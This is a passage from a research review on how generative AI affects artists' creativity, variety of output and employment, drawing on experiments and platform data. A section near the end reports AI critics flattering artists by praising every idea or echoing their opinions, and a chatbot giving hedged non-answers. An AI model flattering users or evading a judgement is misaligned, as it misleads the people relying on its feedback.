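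Hou and colleagues attribute the lost time to expertise fixation, in which a well-practised method stops an expert from seeing a better one. Earlier researchers had demonstrated it in chess, where most expert players chose a familiar five-move win over an unfamiliar three-move win in the same position. Trained designers similarly have their own sequence of sketching, colouring and refining, which a generator disrupts by delivering a whole picture. In the recordings, professionals who used AI only for implementation made 16.3 revisions on average, compared with 13.0 for those without it. They were also more likely to say that the work departed from their usual routine.

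Counting revisions doesn't settle the matter, because designers with high standards would also revise more when a generated picture has faults. The trouble may also come from introducing a generator halfway through the work. A designer who has already sketched an idea by hand has to make the software match it, but one who began with generated pictures doesn't. The professionals who had AI throughout lost less time in implementation than those who got it late, which fits this explanation, though with about 30 people in each group the difference may be due to chance.

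The recordings also show less rapid experimentation than supporters describe. The illustrator in the earlier calculation went from four sketches to 64, but the professionals in this experiment tried an average of 3.7 ideas with AI and 1.9 without it, and nearly all took a single idea forward. In the best-of-n model, going from two independent ideas to four adds about half a standard deviation to the expected score of the best one. The students gained about 1 to 1.5 standard deviations in novelty, so something besides choosing from more ideas must have contributed. The judges compared generated pictures with hand-made sketches at the end of ideation, and a polished picture may look more original than a rough sketch of an equally good idea.

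Hou and colleagues allowed only one round of ideation followed by one of implementation, whereas designers usually go back and forth between the two, as Petra did in Schön's example. Experiments with several rounds test co-creation better.

### What happened on an art-sharing site

In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Zhou and Lee followed artists on one of the largest art-sharing websites for months, whereas artists in an experiment have an afternoon to get used to a tool. The study covers over 4 million works by more than 50,000 people, about 5,800 of whom had adopted image generators such as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E. The data come from the first wave of these tools, so the study now mainly shows how artists responded when the tools first appeared.

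Zhou and Lee compared artists who adopted AI tools with artists who hadn't, using a difference-in-differences design. The average adopter posted about 7 extra works in the month of adoption and 15 in the next. *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art* (2024), a Boston University Digital Business Institute summary of the findings, reports that the increase then settled at about 25%. Visitors also marked works as favourites more often, in about 2% of views before adoption and 3% six months after it.

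Favourites measure popularity with the site's visitors, who are often artists themselves but aren't judging a commission. Artists also chose when to adopt the tools, and a burst of enthusiasm might lead someone both to try a generator and to post more. Zhou and Lee ran several checks for this and concluded that enthusiasm did not explain their results, but unlike Chen and colleagues, they could not assign the tools at random.

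They measured novelty as the distance between works, separately for content (the subject and how its parts relate) and visual style (features of the pixels). Adopters' content became less novel on average over time, though their most novel content became slightly more novel. Visual novelty fell both on average and at its peak.

Peak novelty can rise while average novelty falls, just because people make more work. Suppose an artist makes 16 pictures a month whose novelty follows a bell curve. The most novel will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above her mean. If she makes 25% more, or 20 pictures, the figure rises to 1.87. Her average picture could therefore become almost 0.1 standard deviations less novel, and her most novel picture would still be slightly more novel than before. If she doubles her output to 32 pictures, the figure rises to 2.07, so her average could fall by about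 0.3 standard deviations before her most novel picture became less novel.

Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, tested whether extra output was the whole explanation. They took works that 31,076 creators posted between August 2021 and December 2023 and converted a text description of each work's subject into a point in a space where similar subjects lie close together. They then drew the tightest boundary around all the points, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. They counted the works at the corners of this boundary as novel contributions, because their subjects lay further out than those around them.

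After the open-source Stable Diffusion 1.5 appeared in October 2022, creators who used AI began to contribute more corner works than similar creators who didn't. Averaged over the period since Midjourney's first release in February 2022, they contributed about 2.2% more. When Zhou and colleagues recalculated the boundary as if AI users had made no more works than the others, AI users contributed about 2.1% fewer. The extra output therefore added about 4.3 percentage points, and a lower rate of novelty per work offset nearly half of that gain. The researchers found no sign that combining person and machine produced new subjects except by allowing more attempts.

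Their data do show novelty spreading to more people. Among artists who later used AI, the most successful tenth made almost 35% of the group's corner works before image generators, but only about 23% by the end of 2023. Among non-users, the share stayed above 30%. But the site serves mostly hobbyists, and the method measures how unusual a picture's subject is, not the picture's quality. Zhou and colleagues point out that it would overlook Picasso's combination of Western and African art if the mixture fell between existing subjects. It also ignores visual style, where Zhou and Lee found that variety shrank.

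HKU Bulletin describes a study by Yulin Fang, Bingjie Qian and Yangchen Mou of 415,906 digital paintings by 3,355 artists on a trading site that requires sellers to disclose AI use. AI use was associated with more creative subjects but not more creative styles, and paintings made with AI didn't sell for more. Prices depended mainly on the artist's reputation and on radically original style. If these results hold elsewhere, the AI generators of this period increased novelty of subject, which buyers paid less for than novelty of style.

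### Whether pictures and ideas become more alike

Researchers usually measure homogenisation by using a language model to turn each work, or a description of it, into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the works have nothing in common. A higher average across all pairs means less variety.

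de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same data, puts the overall effect at d = 0.334 in the direction of greater similarity. If variety is compared for one randomly chosen case with AI and one without, the AI case will be the more uniform about 59% of the time. That's a small effect, though it held up when they varied the analysis, and they found no sign that journals' preference for positive results had produced it.

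AI made people's ideas more alike, and the effect was strongest when they looked for solutions to a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the studies also covered writing and visual art, though most tested text tools. A few studies found that people's ideas stayed more alike on new tasks after they had stopped using AI, but De Rooij and Biskjaer regard that result as preliminary because so few studies tested it.

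*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found a much larger loss of variety. Work made with AI was more creative than work made without it (g = 0.27, where g is an effect size corrected for small samples), but the ideas were far less diverse (g = −0.86). With an effect that large, a randomly chosen set of ideas produced with AI would be less diverse than one produced without it about 73% of the time.

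The two estimates differ partly because the larger one rests on much less evidence. Only four of the 28 studies measured diversity, giving six effect sizes from 1,017 participants, and all four used text. Their results varied widely, and leaving out one extreme study reduces the estimate to about −0.66. Most of the four used GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. In one of the four, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found these stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with, but the stories resembled one another more. They compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by accepting the ideas but writers as a group produce a narrower range of stories.

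Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about pictures, that AI had preserved variety. They had a program write a one-sentence caption for each illustration, then measured how similar the captions were among illustrations based on the same passage. They wrote that similarity "does not decline" with AI, but variety is preserved only if similarity does not rise.

That finding is weak evidence against homogenisation. The artists in each comparison illustrated the same passage, so their captions would have been alike with or without AI. A caption such as "a woman waits by a river at night" fits both an ink drawing and a glossy digital painting, so comparing captions can't detect the loss of visual variety that Zhou and Lee reported. It would also miss the drift towards the same realistic style that Ackerman noticed in four image generators. And about a fifth of the artists who were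 offered the generator didn't use it, which would hide part of any effect.

Homogenisation also grows faster than the number of users. Suppose that a share p of artists use the same generator, that pairs of users have an average similarity of s₁, and that all other pairs have an average of s₀. Two randomly chosen artists are both users with probability p², so:

average similarity = s₀ + p² × (s₁ − s₀)

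Adoption of 20% affects only 4% of pairs, while adoption of 80% affects 64%, so quadrupling adoption multiplies the effect by sixteen. With s₀ = 0.50 and s₁ = 0.60, average similarity rises from 0.504 to 0.564. An early study could therefore find almost no change across a market, even if the tool would narrow that market considerably if everyone used it.

Variety would hold up better if artists used different generators. If the 80% were split evenly among four tools with unrelated tendencies, only 16% of pairs of artists would share a tool. Real tools are probably not that independent, because companies train them on overlapping data. Dolan describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. A single chatbot's answers looked original, but the chatbots' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did.

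How much variety remains may depend on how much the person does. The News Minute's *AI-induced cultural stagnation is no longer speculation* describes a January 2026 study in which Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau let generative systems run without human involvement. The output settled on a set of generic images, which the researchers called "visual elevator music". Because no artist chose or redrew anything, the study shows the software's tendency toward generic images but not how well an artist can resist it.

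### Whether newer tools change the results

The generators in most of these studies are now old, and current ones make fewer errors and follow instructions better. The experiments by Hou and colleagues allow a rough test of how such improvements affect designers' work. Midjourney V6.1 made far better pictures than Stable Diffusion V1.1, and trained designers also gained more from it during ideation. But the newer tool still added time during implementation. This suggests that the extra time came partly from fitting generated material into a designer's way of working, not just from flaws in the pictures, though the two experiments also differed in their tasks and participants.

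Stronger text models haven't clearly been more useful creative partners either. In the analysis by Holzner and colleagues, people working with GPT-3.5 gained more in creativity (g = 0.59) than people working with its successor, GPT-4 (g = 0.09). These figures come from separate studies with different tasks, so the difference may not be due to the models.

The most recent evidence on variety is consistent with the older studies. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen and Singla (2026) had many online participants write stories and develop hypotheses with AI agents current that year. The agents could improve the work and reduce effort, but variety fell as more people used them. More detailed exchanges between person and agent reduced the loss, as did giving people agents that behaved differently from one another. Both tasks involved text, so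 the loss may differ for pictures.

The newest trial of AI's effect on speed is *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026), by staff of the design software company Figma. They randomly gave some of 50 product designers and 50 product managers access to Figma Make, which builds a working prototype from a conversation. Among those who completed the three tasks, people with access took about 20% less time, and the managers gained more than the designers. Leaving out people who didn't finish could make the tool look faster or slower than it is, and Figma sells the tool. The saving may not carry over to work such as illustrating a novel, where the requirements are less clear than for an app screen.

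Newer tools could change the shape of the curve that Chen and colleagues measured, leading artists to stop either sooner or later. Their argument that the flattening is mathematically inevitable assumes that reaching excellence takes as long as it did before. If a better generator only makes the first picture more impressive, less is left to gain and artists will stop even sooner. If it also lets an artist correct an expression or a pose precisely, each further 15 minutes will add more, and she will have more reason to keep working. To distinguish these effects, an experiment would have to score the drawings as they developed, because the finished pictures can't show whether an artist stopped because she was satisfied or because more work had stopped helping.

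## Whether exchanging feedback works better than asking for finished output

The experiments on drawing and poster design gave some people a generator and let them use it as they liked. The results therefore mix the effects of having AI make the picture and having it help artists judge and revise their own. To test whether exchanging feedback helps, researchers have to control what the AI does, for example by having it write for one group and only comment for another. Most experiments of this kind use text, because a language model can comment on writing as easily as it can produce it.

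### Drafts compared with comments

Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, asked experts and non-experts to write advertisements. Some worked without AI, while others used a language model either as a ghostwriter, which drafted the text, or as a sounding board, which commented on what they had written. Chen and Chan measured the advertisements' quality by how many clicks they received from potential customers on social media.

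Non-experts who received comments from the AI wrote better advertisements than non-experts without AI, and closed the gap with the experts. Their texts also came closer in meaning to what experts wrote. Using the AI as a ghostwriter gave no significant benefit, and experts who did so performed worse than experts working alone. Chen and Chan attribute this to anchoring, in which people stay close to the first version they see. An expert may improve a generated draft and still end up with a weaker advertisement than she would have written herself.

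*Harnessing Abundance* (2026), a paper on collaboration with generative AI, attributes the experts' losses to their getting generated text when they needed a different kind of support. The comments may not suit every artist either. If they make a beginner's work more like an expert's, they may make it more conventional as well as better. That's fine for an advertisement, but an illustrator trying to develop her own style may not want it.

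*Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025) cites a related finding by McGuire and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. People who created something together with a model felt more capable than people who only edited its output, and this confidence went with more creative work. A person's role may therefore matter even when the model is the same.

Maier and colleagues compared several roles for AI by asking 486 people in Britain to invent a new use for a car part, such as the cameras or speakers. They randomly assigned participants to work with no AI, an ordinary chatbot, or a model in one of three modes. In the suggestion mode, the model offered three alternatives to the person's idea and then three ways of developing it. In the question mode, it supplied facts about car parts and comparisons with other fields, then asked questions about the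 person's chosen idea. In the rewriting mode, the person typed an idea of up to ten words and the model turned it into a full proposal, which the person could edit. Four people with experience in a car maker's innovation department scored the results for originality and usefulness.

| Help from AI | Quality | Variety | Sense of ownership (1–7) | Felt creative (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
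| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 4.79 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 4.68 | 50 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 4.70 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 5.09 | 60 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 4.63 | 41 |

Rewriting raised quality by 0.55 standard deviations compared with no AI, and questions raised it by 0.36, so on quality alone, handing the idea over worked at least as well as discussing it. But ideas from the question mode were 0.76 standard deviations more varied than the rewritten ones, based on how far each idea lay from the average of the others in its group (the variety column). They were also more varied than the same people's first ideas, whereas rewriting and suggestions both reduced variety.

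The ordinary chatbot did not improve quality, although people could exchange as much feedback with it as they liked. Maier and colleagues think people need some experience of prompting to use an ordinary chatbot well on a complex task. Someone who doesn't know what is wrong with an idea may not know what to ask about it.

In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for British students that would cost less than £40, and 320 students judged them. Questions and single-step rewriting raised quality by about the same amount, 0.49 and 0.50 standard deviations. Another mode, in which the model led the person through several steps and offered suggestions to choose from at each one, raised it by 0.39, so extra steps alone did not increase the gain. Products from this mode were about as varied as those from the question mode. The students were also more inclined to buy products from these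 two modes than from single-step rewriting, though Maier and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory.

These experiments used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, but guidance still seems to help with newer models. *CoWriter* (2026) presents a writing assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that guides a writer through each step of the process and keeps asking for contributions. The writers who tried it, human judges and AI judges all preferred its documents to those from a strong comparison system. The writers also felt more engaged and had a stronger sense of ownership. They were students and graduates, and they wrote on a moderate number of topics.

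### Ten problems without improvement

If people learn to work with AI by doing it, their joint results should improve with practice. Luan, Kim and Zhou tested this in three studies in *Augmented Learning for Joint Creativity in Human-GenAI Co-Creation* (2025). In the first, 162 people proposed solutions to ten social and environmental problems, such as saving water or keeping a park free of litter (Cambridge Judge Business School, *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative*, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with a chatbot, and judges scored each idea.

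The human-AI pairs did not become more creative over the ten problems. According to Rice Business Wisdom's *What’s the Secret to Continuous Creativity With Gen AI?*, they began well ahead of the people working alone, who improved with practice and caught up by the seventh problem. Boredom late in a long session doesn't explain the result, because Luan and colleagues found that the pairs' scores fell slightly over the first three problems.

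Each round brought a new problem, so the study tested whether pairs learn to collaborate, not whether repeatedly revising an idea improves it. The conversations within each round are more relevant to an illustrator revising one picture, and Luan and colleagues examined them in their second study. Its 166 participants played members of a steel company's personnel department and dealt with overlong coffee breaks, a worker who wanted a raise for running a faster machine, and theft by employees.

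People used the chatbot in three ways. They proposed ideas for it to respond to, asked it for ideas, or worked with it to criticise, combine and reshape existing ideas. Luan and colleagues call this last activity idea co-development. In both studies, co-development was the only activity that predicted higher creativity, and people did less of it as they moved from one problem to the next. According to the researchers' model, it fell by roughly half over the ten problems of the first study. Asking for more ideas had no reliable relationship with creativity, which surprised Kim because generating ideas does help human teams.

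Luan and colleagues also divided co-development into exchanging feedback and refining the idea, and only refinement predicted higher creativity. They interpret this exploratory result cautiously because they see the two as parts of one activity. It still suggests that feedback helps little unless someone uses it to change the work.

In the third study, another 166 people worked on two tasks with the chatbot. Before the second, some read advice on co-development. The advice was to compare the merits of ideas, expand or combine them, look at a problem from another angle, cut unnecessary parts and set limits such as cost. Only those who read it improved significantly.

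One participant's messages show what following the advice could mean in practice. Before reading it, the participant asked three separate questions about how to report toxic waste. Afterwards, they sent nine messages about a clothing recycling scheme, asking several times for a shorter plan, merging the proposals and finally dropping everything except workshops led by local artists. The chatbot wrote all the plans, and the participant decided what to keep, much as an art director would.

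The advice also told people that co-development was "the key to creativity", so some of the improvement could have come from greater effort. A comparison group given equally encouraging advice about something else would have shown how much. The tasks also called only for verbal ideas. People can easily ask a chatbot to shorten a plan or make it cheaper, but an artist may not be able to say what is wrong with a face in a picture. In the experiment with Tiamat, quality levelled off after about an hour of working with a generated picture, so refinement may help less with images than with plans.

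### How many exchanges help

Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, measured how results changed with the number of messages. At Ca' Foscari University of Venice, 360 people, mostly students, spent about 15 minutes writing a short text about what they would create if they could create by thought alone. The researchers randomly gave 212 of them access to ChatGPT. Evaluators who didn't know which participants had access scored the texts' creativity from 1 to 10.

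Access raised the average score by 0.3 points, but only people who used it gained. Those who had access and sent no messages did no better than those without AI. Among users, the relationship between score and number of messages, q, was roughly:

gain from messages = 0.269 × q − 0.017 × q²

Three messages are associated with a gain of about 0.65 points. The gain peaks at about eight messages (0.269 ÷ (2 × 0.017)), where it is about 1.06 points, then falls to 0.78 at 12 and disappears by 16.

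The participants chose how many messages to send, so those who sent eight may have been more interested in the task to begin with. Few sent that many, and the average was about three, so the estimate of the peak is uncertain. Huang (2025), discussed by Atzori and colleagues, provides better evidence. In two online experiments on business plans, Huang varied the number of messages people were allowed to send and also found that creativity rose and then fell.

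Atzori and colleagues think their curve shows people exploring and revising, because someone who only wanted to copy an answer would need just one message. But texts that shared more wording with the chatbot's replies scored higher, and asking for an idea helped mostly because people who asked went on to use more of the chatbot's language. Some writers were probably going back and forth with the chatbot over text it had written, which is a feedback loop, but the quality may come largely from the chatbot's prose.

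### An AI critic for drawings

Artly, the program that critiques an unfinished illustration and leaves the drawing to the artist, comes closer to what illustrators need. Rajabli and colleagues asked 38 digital artists to try it on their own work in sessions of about half an hour. Everyone could upload reference images or have the program search for similar ones, and 20 could also have it generate variations of their picture to use as references. The program watermarked the variations so that nobody could use them as finished art. The artists' average age was 22, but almost four fifths had at least three years' experience.

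Twenty-five of the 38 wrote that the feedback was helpful. They liked being able to get criticism at any time, especially when it showed a grasp of the basics. One artist wanted criticism but said that "most people I know don't understand art theory". Another took the advice on anatomy and left the advice on colour for later. A third, who mostly used muted colours, decided to try a few vibrant accents. Twenty said they viewed AI more favourably after using the program, while 11 said such tools did not address their main concerns, which included copyright and the replacement of artists.

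Two of the study's three professionals and one advanced artist said the feedback didn't help them. They called the advice vague or too basic, and one saw "no way of telling if the AI understands what your vision really is". Rajabli and colleagues think that highly skilled artists have specific intentions that tags such as "warm tones" can't convey. This is the problem of tacit knowledge that Schön described. A beginner's drawing may contain an arm that is wrong by any standard, but criticising a professional's picture requires information about what the artist was aiming for.

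Artly used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one would probably give less generic advice. Rajabli and colleagues expect the difficulty to remain even with a stronger model, because the picture does not contain the artist's intention. A program that asked about the intention before commenting, like the question mode Maier and colleagues tested, might partly overcome the difficulty.

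Adding image generation changed less than the researchers expected. Only eight of the 20 artists who could generate variations did. These eight opened the general feedback a median of about 1.5 times per picture, compared with 2.4 times for everyone else, so the generated images seem to have drawn attention away from the feedback. The eight were somewhat more likely to feel creative afterwards but slightly less likely to say that they had found new ideas. Rajabli and colleagues suggest that the variations encouraged people to play, while the comments gave them specific things to try. Because only eight people used the feature, and they chose to, the differences could also be due to chance or to the kind of artist who likes generated images.

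The positive results are hard to trust because the first author recruited the participants from the more than 250,000 followers he teaches digital art to online, and the program included his own tutorials. Four artists sent in before and after versions of their pictures, but nobody scored them. The study is good evidence that some artists will welcome an AI that criticises without drawing, but it can't show whether their drawing improved.

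Rajabli and colleagues review similar tools built by other researchers. ArtKrit helps people practise by copying a reference image. Johnston, Pappin and Thue designed a feedback program with four visual artists in 2026, but users could describe their aims only in text. Similar tools helped interface and graphic designers spot mistakes or feel more confident. Arita and colleagues found that people often could not tell AI-written art criticism from human criticism, but criticism can sound expert and still be wrong about the picture.

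### When the critic flatters

Ackerman's AI assistants praised almost every idea for his graphic novellas. Praise is pleasant, but an artist who asks for feedback wants to learn something she doesn't already know. Suppose that her own judgement of her pictures has a correlation of r with their true quality, and that the critic's judgement is equally good. If she averages the two opinions, the correlation of the average with true quality is:

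combined accuracy = r ÷ √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

Here ρ is the correlation between her opinion and the critic's. If r = 0.6 and the critic's mistakes are independent of hers, their opinions correlate only because both partly track quality, so ρ is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and their combined accuracy is 0.73. If the critic works out what she thinks and repeats it, ρ is 1 and the accuracy stays at 0.6. In the best-of-n model with 16 variants, the independent critic raises her expected gain from 1.06 to 1.29 standard deviations, while the critic who repeats her opinion adds nothing.

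Flattery distorts the choice among pictures when the critic praises them all so highly that the scores no longer differ, or agrees with whatever the artist has just said. An artist can reduce the second problem by asking for criticism before she reveals her own opinion. Flattery that raises every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged, but it can still make her stop too soon if she decides when a piece is finished by how much the critic likes it.

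Artly's opening screen lists only what works in each category, and the artist must open a category to see what needs improving. The artists seem to have liked this gentle approach. One felt that she was learning how to improve "rather than feel belittled". Beginners may give up if a critic discourages them, so some praise is probably worthwhile if the criticism follows. Rajabli and colleagues did not measure whether the program praised weak drawings too much.

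Overly cautious feedback can be as useless as praise. In the steel company study, one participant asked the chatbot whether it preferred tracking employees' time or offering them incentives. It answered that both had benefits and the best choice depended on the company's culture. Luan and colleagues counted the exchange as co-development, but the participant was no closer to a decision. AI critics told to disagree, like Ackerman's, help only if their objections depend on the work, since objecting to everything is as uninformative as liking everything.

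### When the person only chooses

A feedback loop also fails when the person stops contributing. Maier and colleagues read 20 conversations from each mode in their car experiment. In the rewriting mode, 90% of people accepted the model's version without developing it further. In the suggestion mode, a quarter added nothing and more than half added only minor details, often ones the model had already proposed. People in the suggestion mode reported about as much mental effort as those in the question mode but did not gain significantly in quality. Their effort may have gone into reading and weighing suggestions.

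In the question mode, everyone developed the idea substantially, and 40% added something new. One person who had proposed using car cameras for video calls turned the idea into a personal security system after the model mentioned that the cameras could see in low light and infrared. Across the modes, people who developed their ideas more produced more varied ones, but the judges did not rate those ideas significantly higher.

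A field experiment at a technology consulting firm points the same way. According to Tulane University, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*, randomly assigned 250 employees to receive either ChatGPT or no AI for a week, and supervisors and outside reviewers then judged their creativity. Employees with ChatGPT produced more novel and practical ideas on average, but those who benefited most were good at managing their own thinking by planning, reflecting and changing their approach as needed. Because the researchers did not randomly assign this skill, other differences between employees may explain part of the pattern.

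A person who keeps thinking may find even poor suggestions useful. *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?* (Walton, Evans and colleagues at Swansea University, 2024) describes an online game in which players designed a simple two-dimensional car to travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. An evolutionary algorithm, which is not generative AI, worked on the same problem alongside them, breeding new designs from earlier ones. Players could open galleries of its designs. Three showed a varied selection of the best cars found so far, and a fourth showed earlier designs picked at random, including bad ones.

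In half of the 808 recorded sessions, people only watched. Among those who took part, players who opened at least one gallery improved their cars by 373% on average, compared with 197% for the rest. Gallery users also stayed for about 22 minutes instead of nine, so the extra time, or the enthusiasm that kept them there, could explain much of the difference.

Walton and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the selected designs helped the process more than the random ones, and concluded that a mixture of the two was beneficial. In a smaller laboratory test with 12 engineering students, five preferred the random gallery overall, four preferred the selected one and three were undecided. One student chose weak cars on purpose to explore new ideas. Students who took no designs from either gallery still said they had used the galleries for inspiration.

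The game showed the distance each car had travelled, so players could see at once when a suggestion was poor. An illustrator gets no such number and has to judge for herself whether a composition is weak. Odd or imperfect suggestions are therefore likely to help artists with good judgement more than beginners, who might adopt the faults.

### Feeling creative and being judged creative

People's feelings about their work are a poor guide to how others will judge it. In the car experiment, the people whose ideas the model rewrote scored highest and felt the least creative. The people without AI scored lowest and felt most strongly that the idea was theirs.

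People can also make the opposite mistake. Rajabli and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which AI did not make people's thinking more creative, although participants in one of them believed it had given them inspiration and new perspectives. In the Swansea laboratory, three students who thought the random gallery was better took more designs from the selected one. The artists who felt more creative after generating variations in Artly may be right about their work, but only outside judges comparing the pictures could confirm it.

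How artists feel about their work still matters for its own sake, especially if they draw for enjoyment. In the car experiment, questions were the only kind of help that significantly improved people's ideas while leaving them with most of their sense of ownership. Their ownership ratings averaged 5.71 out of 7, compared with 6.11 for people who had no AI, so an artist who cares most about the work being her own may still prefer to work without it.

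## What employment and platform data show about artists' work

An artist who chooses to work without AI still competes for viewers and clients with people who use it. Surveys of lost commissions depend heavily on who answers them. Records of what artists posted, sold and earned avoid that weakness, but other things were also affecting artists' incomes when image generators arrived, and researchers can separate those effects from AI's in only a few of these records.

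### Illustrators who did not adopt the generator

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, the largest site for anime- and manga-style art, where users upload more than 20,000 posts a day. The NovelAI image generator launched on 3 October 2022. It used Stable Diffusion, drew anime characters unusually well and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics. Comics need consistent characters, which the generator could not produce. When Kim and colleagues asked it twice for the same guitarist in a business suit, the shirt buttons and the parts of the guitar changed between pictures.

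Because of this difference, comic artists could serve as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences design. The study covered posts from April 2021 to March 2023 by 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists who had posted before the launch. Only 0.49% of these illustrators and 0.27% of the comic artists went on to post mainly AI pictures. Illustrators who joined the site after the launch made almost 90% of the AI content. Newcomers who used AI posted about 15 illustrations a month, while established illustrators posted 1.6.

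The model that Kim and colleagues fitted has roughly this form:

expected posts in a month = exp(artist's usual level + trend in her franchise that month + β × D)

D is 1 for illustrators after the launch and 0 otherwise. The first term allows for some artists always posting more than others. The second allows for events such as a new season of *Naruto*, which may prompt a burst of fan art. The percentage change for illustrators is exp(β) − 1. Kim and colleagues estimated β at −0.107, so illustrators posted 10.1% less than they would have had they followed the same path as comic artists. The two groups' posting had moved together in the eight months before the launch, which makes the comparison more believable.

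The most prolific illustrators cut back the most. The top 1%, who had posted more than 12 times a month, reduced their posts by about 15%, and those in the middle by 7% to 10%, while the less active half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that beginners may have used AI for first sketches or details, a use that Pixiv's label for AI pictures would not record. The larger cuts among prolific illustrators may explain why earlier studies, which looked at popular and productive artists, found larger falls of 21% to 38%.

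Artists who sold subscriptions or books through their posts seemed to suffer more. Commercial illustrators posted 14.3% less than expected, compared with 9.4% for the others. But the larger figure depends on what commercial comic artists were doing. The coefficients in the paper allow a comparison of all the groups with non-commercial comic artists:

| Group | Posts after the launch, relative to non-commercial comic artists |
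|---|---|
| Non-commercial illustrators | −9.4% |
| Commercial illustrators | −3.9% |
| Commercial comic artists | +12.1% |

Most of the 14.3% gap arose because commercial comic artists posted more. The figure is a fair measure of the harm if commercial illustrators would also have posted more without the generator, but it is too high if comic artists were responding to something that mattered mainly to them. They may have been responding to the return of large conventions after the pandemic, since they post samples to advertise the books they sell there. Kim and colleagues use a convention in August 2022 to explain an odd month in their data on viewers.

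### Viewers, franchises and income

Pixiv users can bookmark pictures to save them. After the launch, each human-made illustration received 28.5% to 32.4% fewer new bookmarks a month than expected from comparable comics. Crowding by AI pictures probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If viewers saved a fixed number of pictures and liked AI pictures as much as human ones, human illustrations would keep 78% of the bookmarks in their category and human comics 96%, a relative fall of about 19%. AI illustrations were actually slightly less popular, with 63 bookmarks a month in their first three months against 75 for human ones. Viewers may have lost some interest in illustrations generally, or comics may have become more popular for other reasons.

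AI pictures also crowded some franchises much more than others. Kim and colleagues measured this by dividing each franchise's monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by its monthly number of illustrations before it. The ratio was highest for the video game *Genshin Impact* and almost zero for the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen*. Where the ratio was 0.3 higher, illustrators' posts fell by about 4% more and bookmarks by about 30% more. The result for bookmarks is strong, but the result for posts is only weakly significant (p = 0.075) and could plausibly be due to chance.

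Some illustrators changed what they drew. The 15% whose usual subjects overlapped most with AI pictures cut their use of heavily crowded tags, such as descriptions of hair or clothing, by roughly two percentage points, from about a fifth of the time. Those most exposed through their choice of franchise drew from an average of 0.06 more franchises a month, equivalent to one illustrator in 17 adding a franchise.

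An illustrator may post less because she is busy with paid commissions or has moved her best work to a subscription site, so fewer posts don't necessarily mean less income. She may also earn less while posting just as often, if fewer viewers become subscribers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they do not see artists' full earnings and that they cover only a short period, six months, after the launch. They also drop each artist from the data after the last month in which she posts, so someone who gave up for good in November 2022 isn't counted as posting nothing from December onwards. If more illustrators than comic artists gave up, the true fall is larger than 10.1%.

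Pixiv takes a 10% commission when artists sell subscriptions or accept paid requests through the site, so it has records of those payments. It could match them to each artist's posts to find out whether illustrators in crowded franchises lost income or only viewers.

### Other platforms and freelance work

Similar studies of other sites also measure activity rather than income, and some have further problems. Lin, in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found that digital artists on the art site DeviantArt published 21% fewer works than makers of physical crafts after the site introduced its own image generator on 11 November 2022. But DeviantArt also began including members' pictures in training data by default, so some artists may have withheld work in protest or to protect their style, rather than because AI pictures were taking their audience. The differences between franchises on Pixiv are harder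 to explain as protest, although artists' fear of having their work used for training could also be strongest where the software imitates a franchise best.

Sales are a closer measure of artists' income than uploads are. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares an online image marketplace before and after it allowed labelled AI images. Buyers substituted AI images for some others, but the market grew because AI images added more sales than they replaced. In the earlier calculation of illustrators' hours, strong growth in demand could make up for the time a tool saves. Here the growth came from AI images, so it would help only the sellers who offered them. The marketplace also chose when to allow AI images, possibly because it expected demand to rise. A better test would follow each seller's income across all the sites where she sells.

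Freelance job platforms record what clients ask for and sometimes what they pay. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found that freelancers in writing and related work got about 2% fewer jobs a month after ChatGPT appeared and earned about 5% less. Together, these figures imply that pay per job fell by about 3%. They found similar losses in image work after image generators were released, and a record of good work did not protect freelancers. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted job posts. Posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for work that depends on manual skills, and posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

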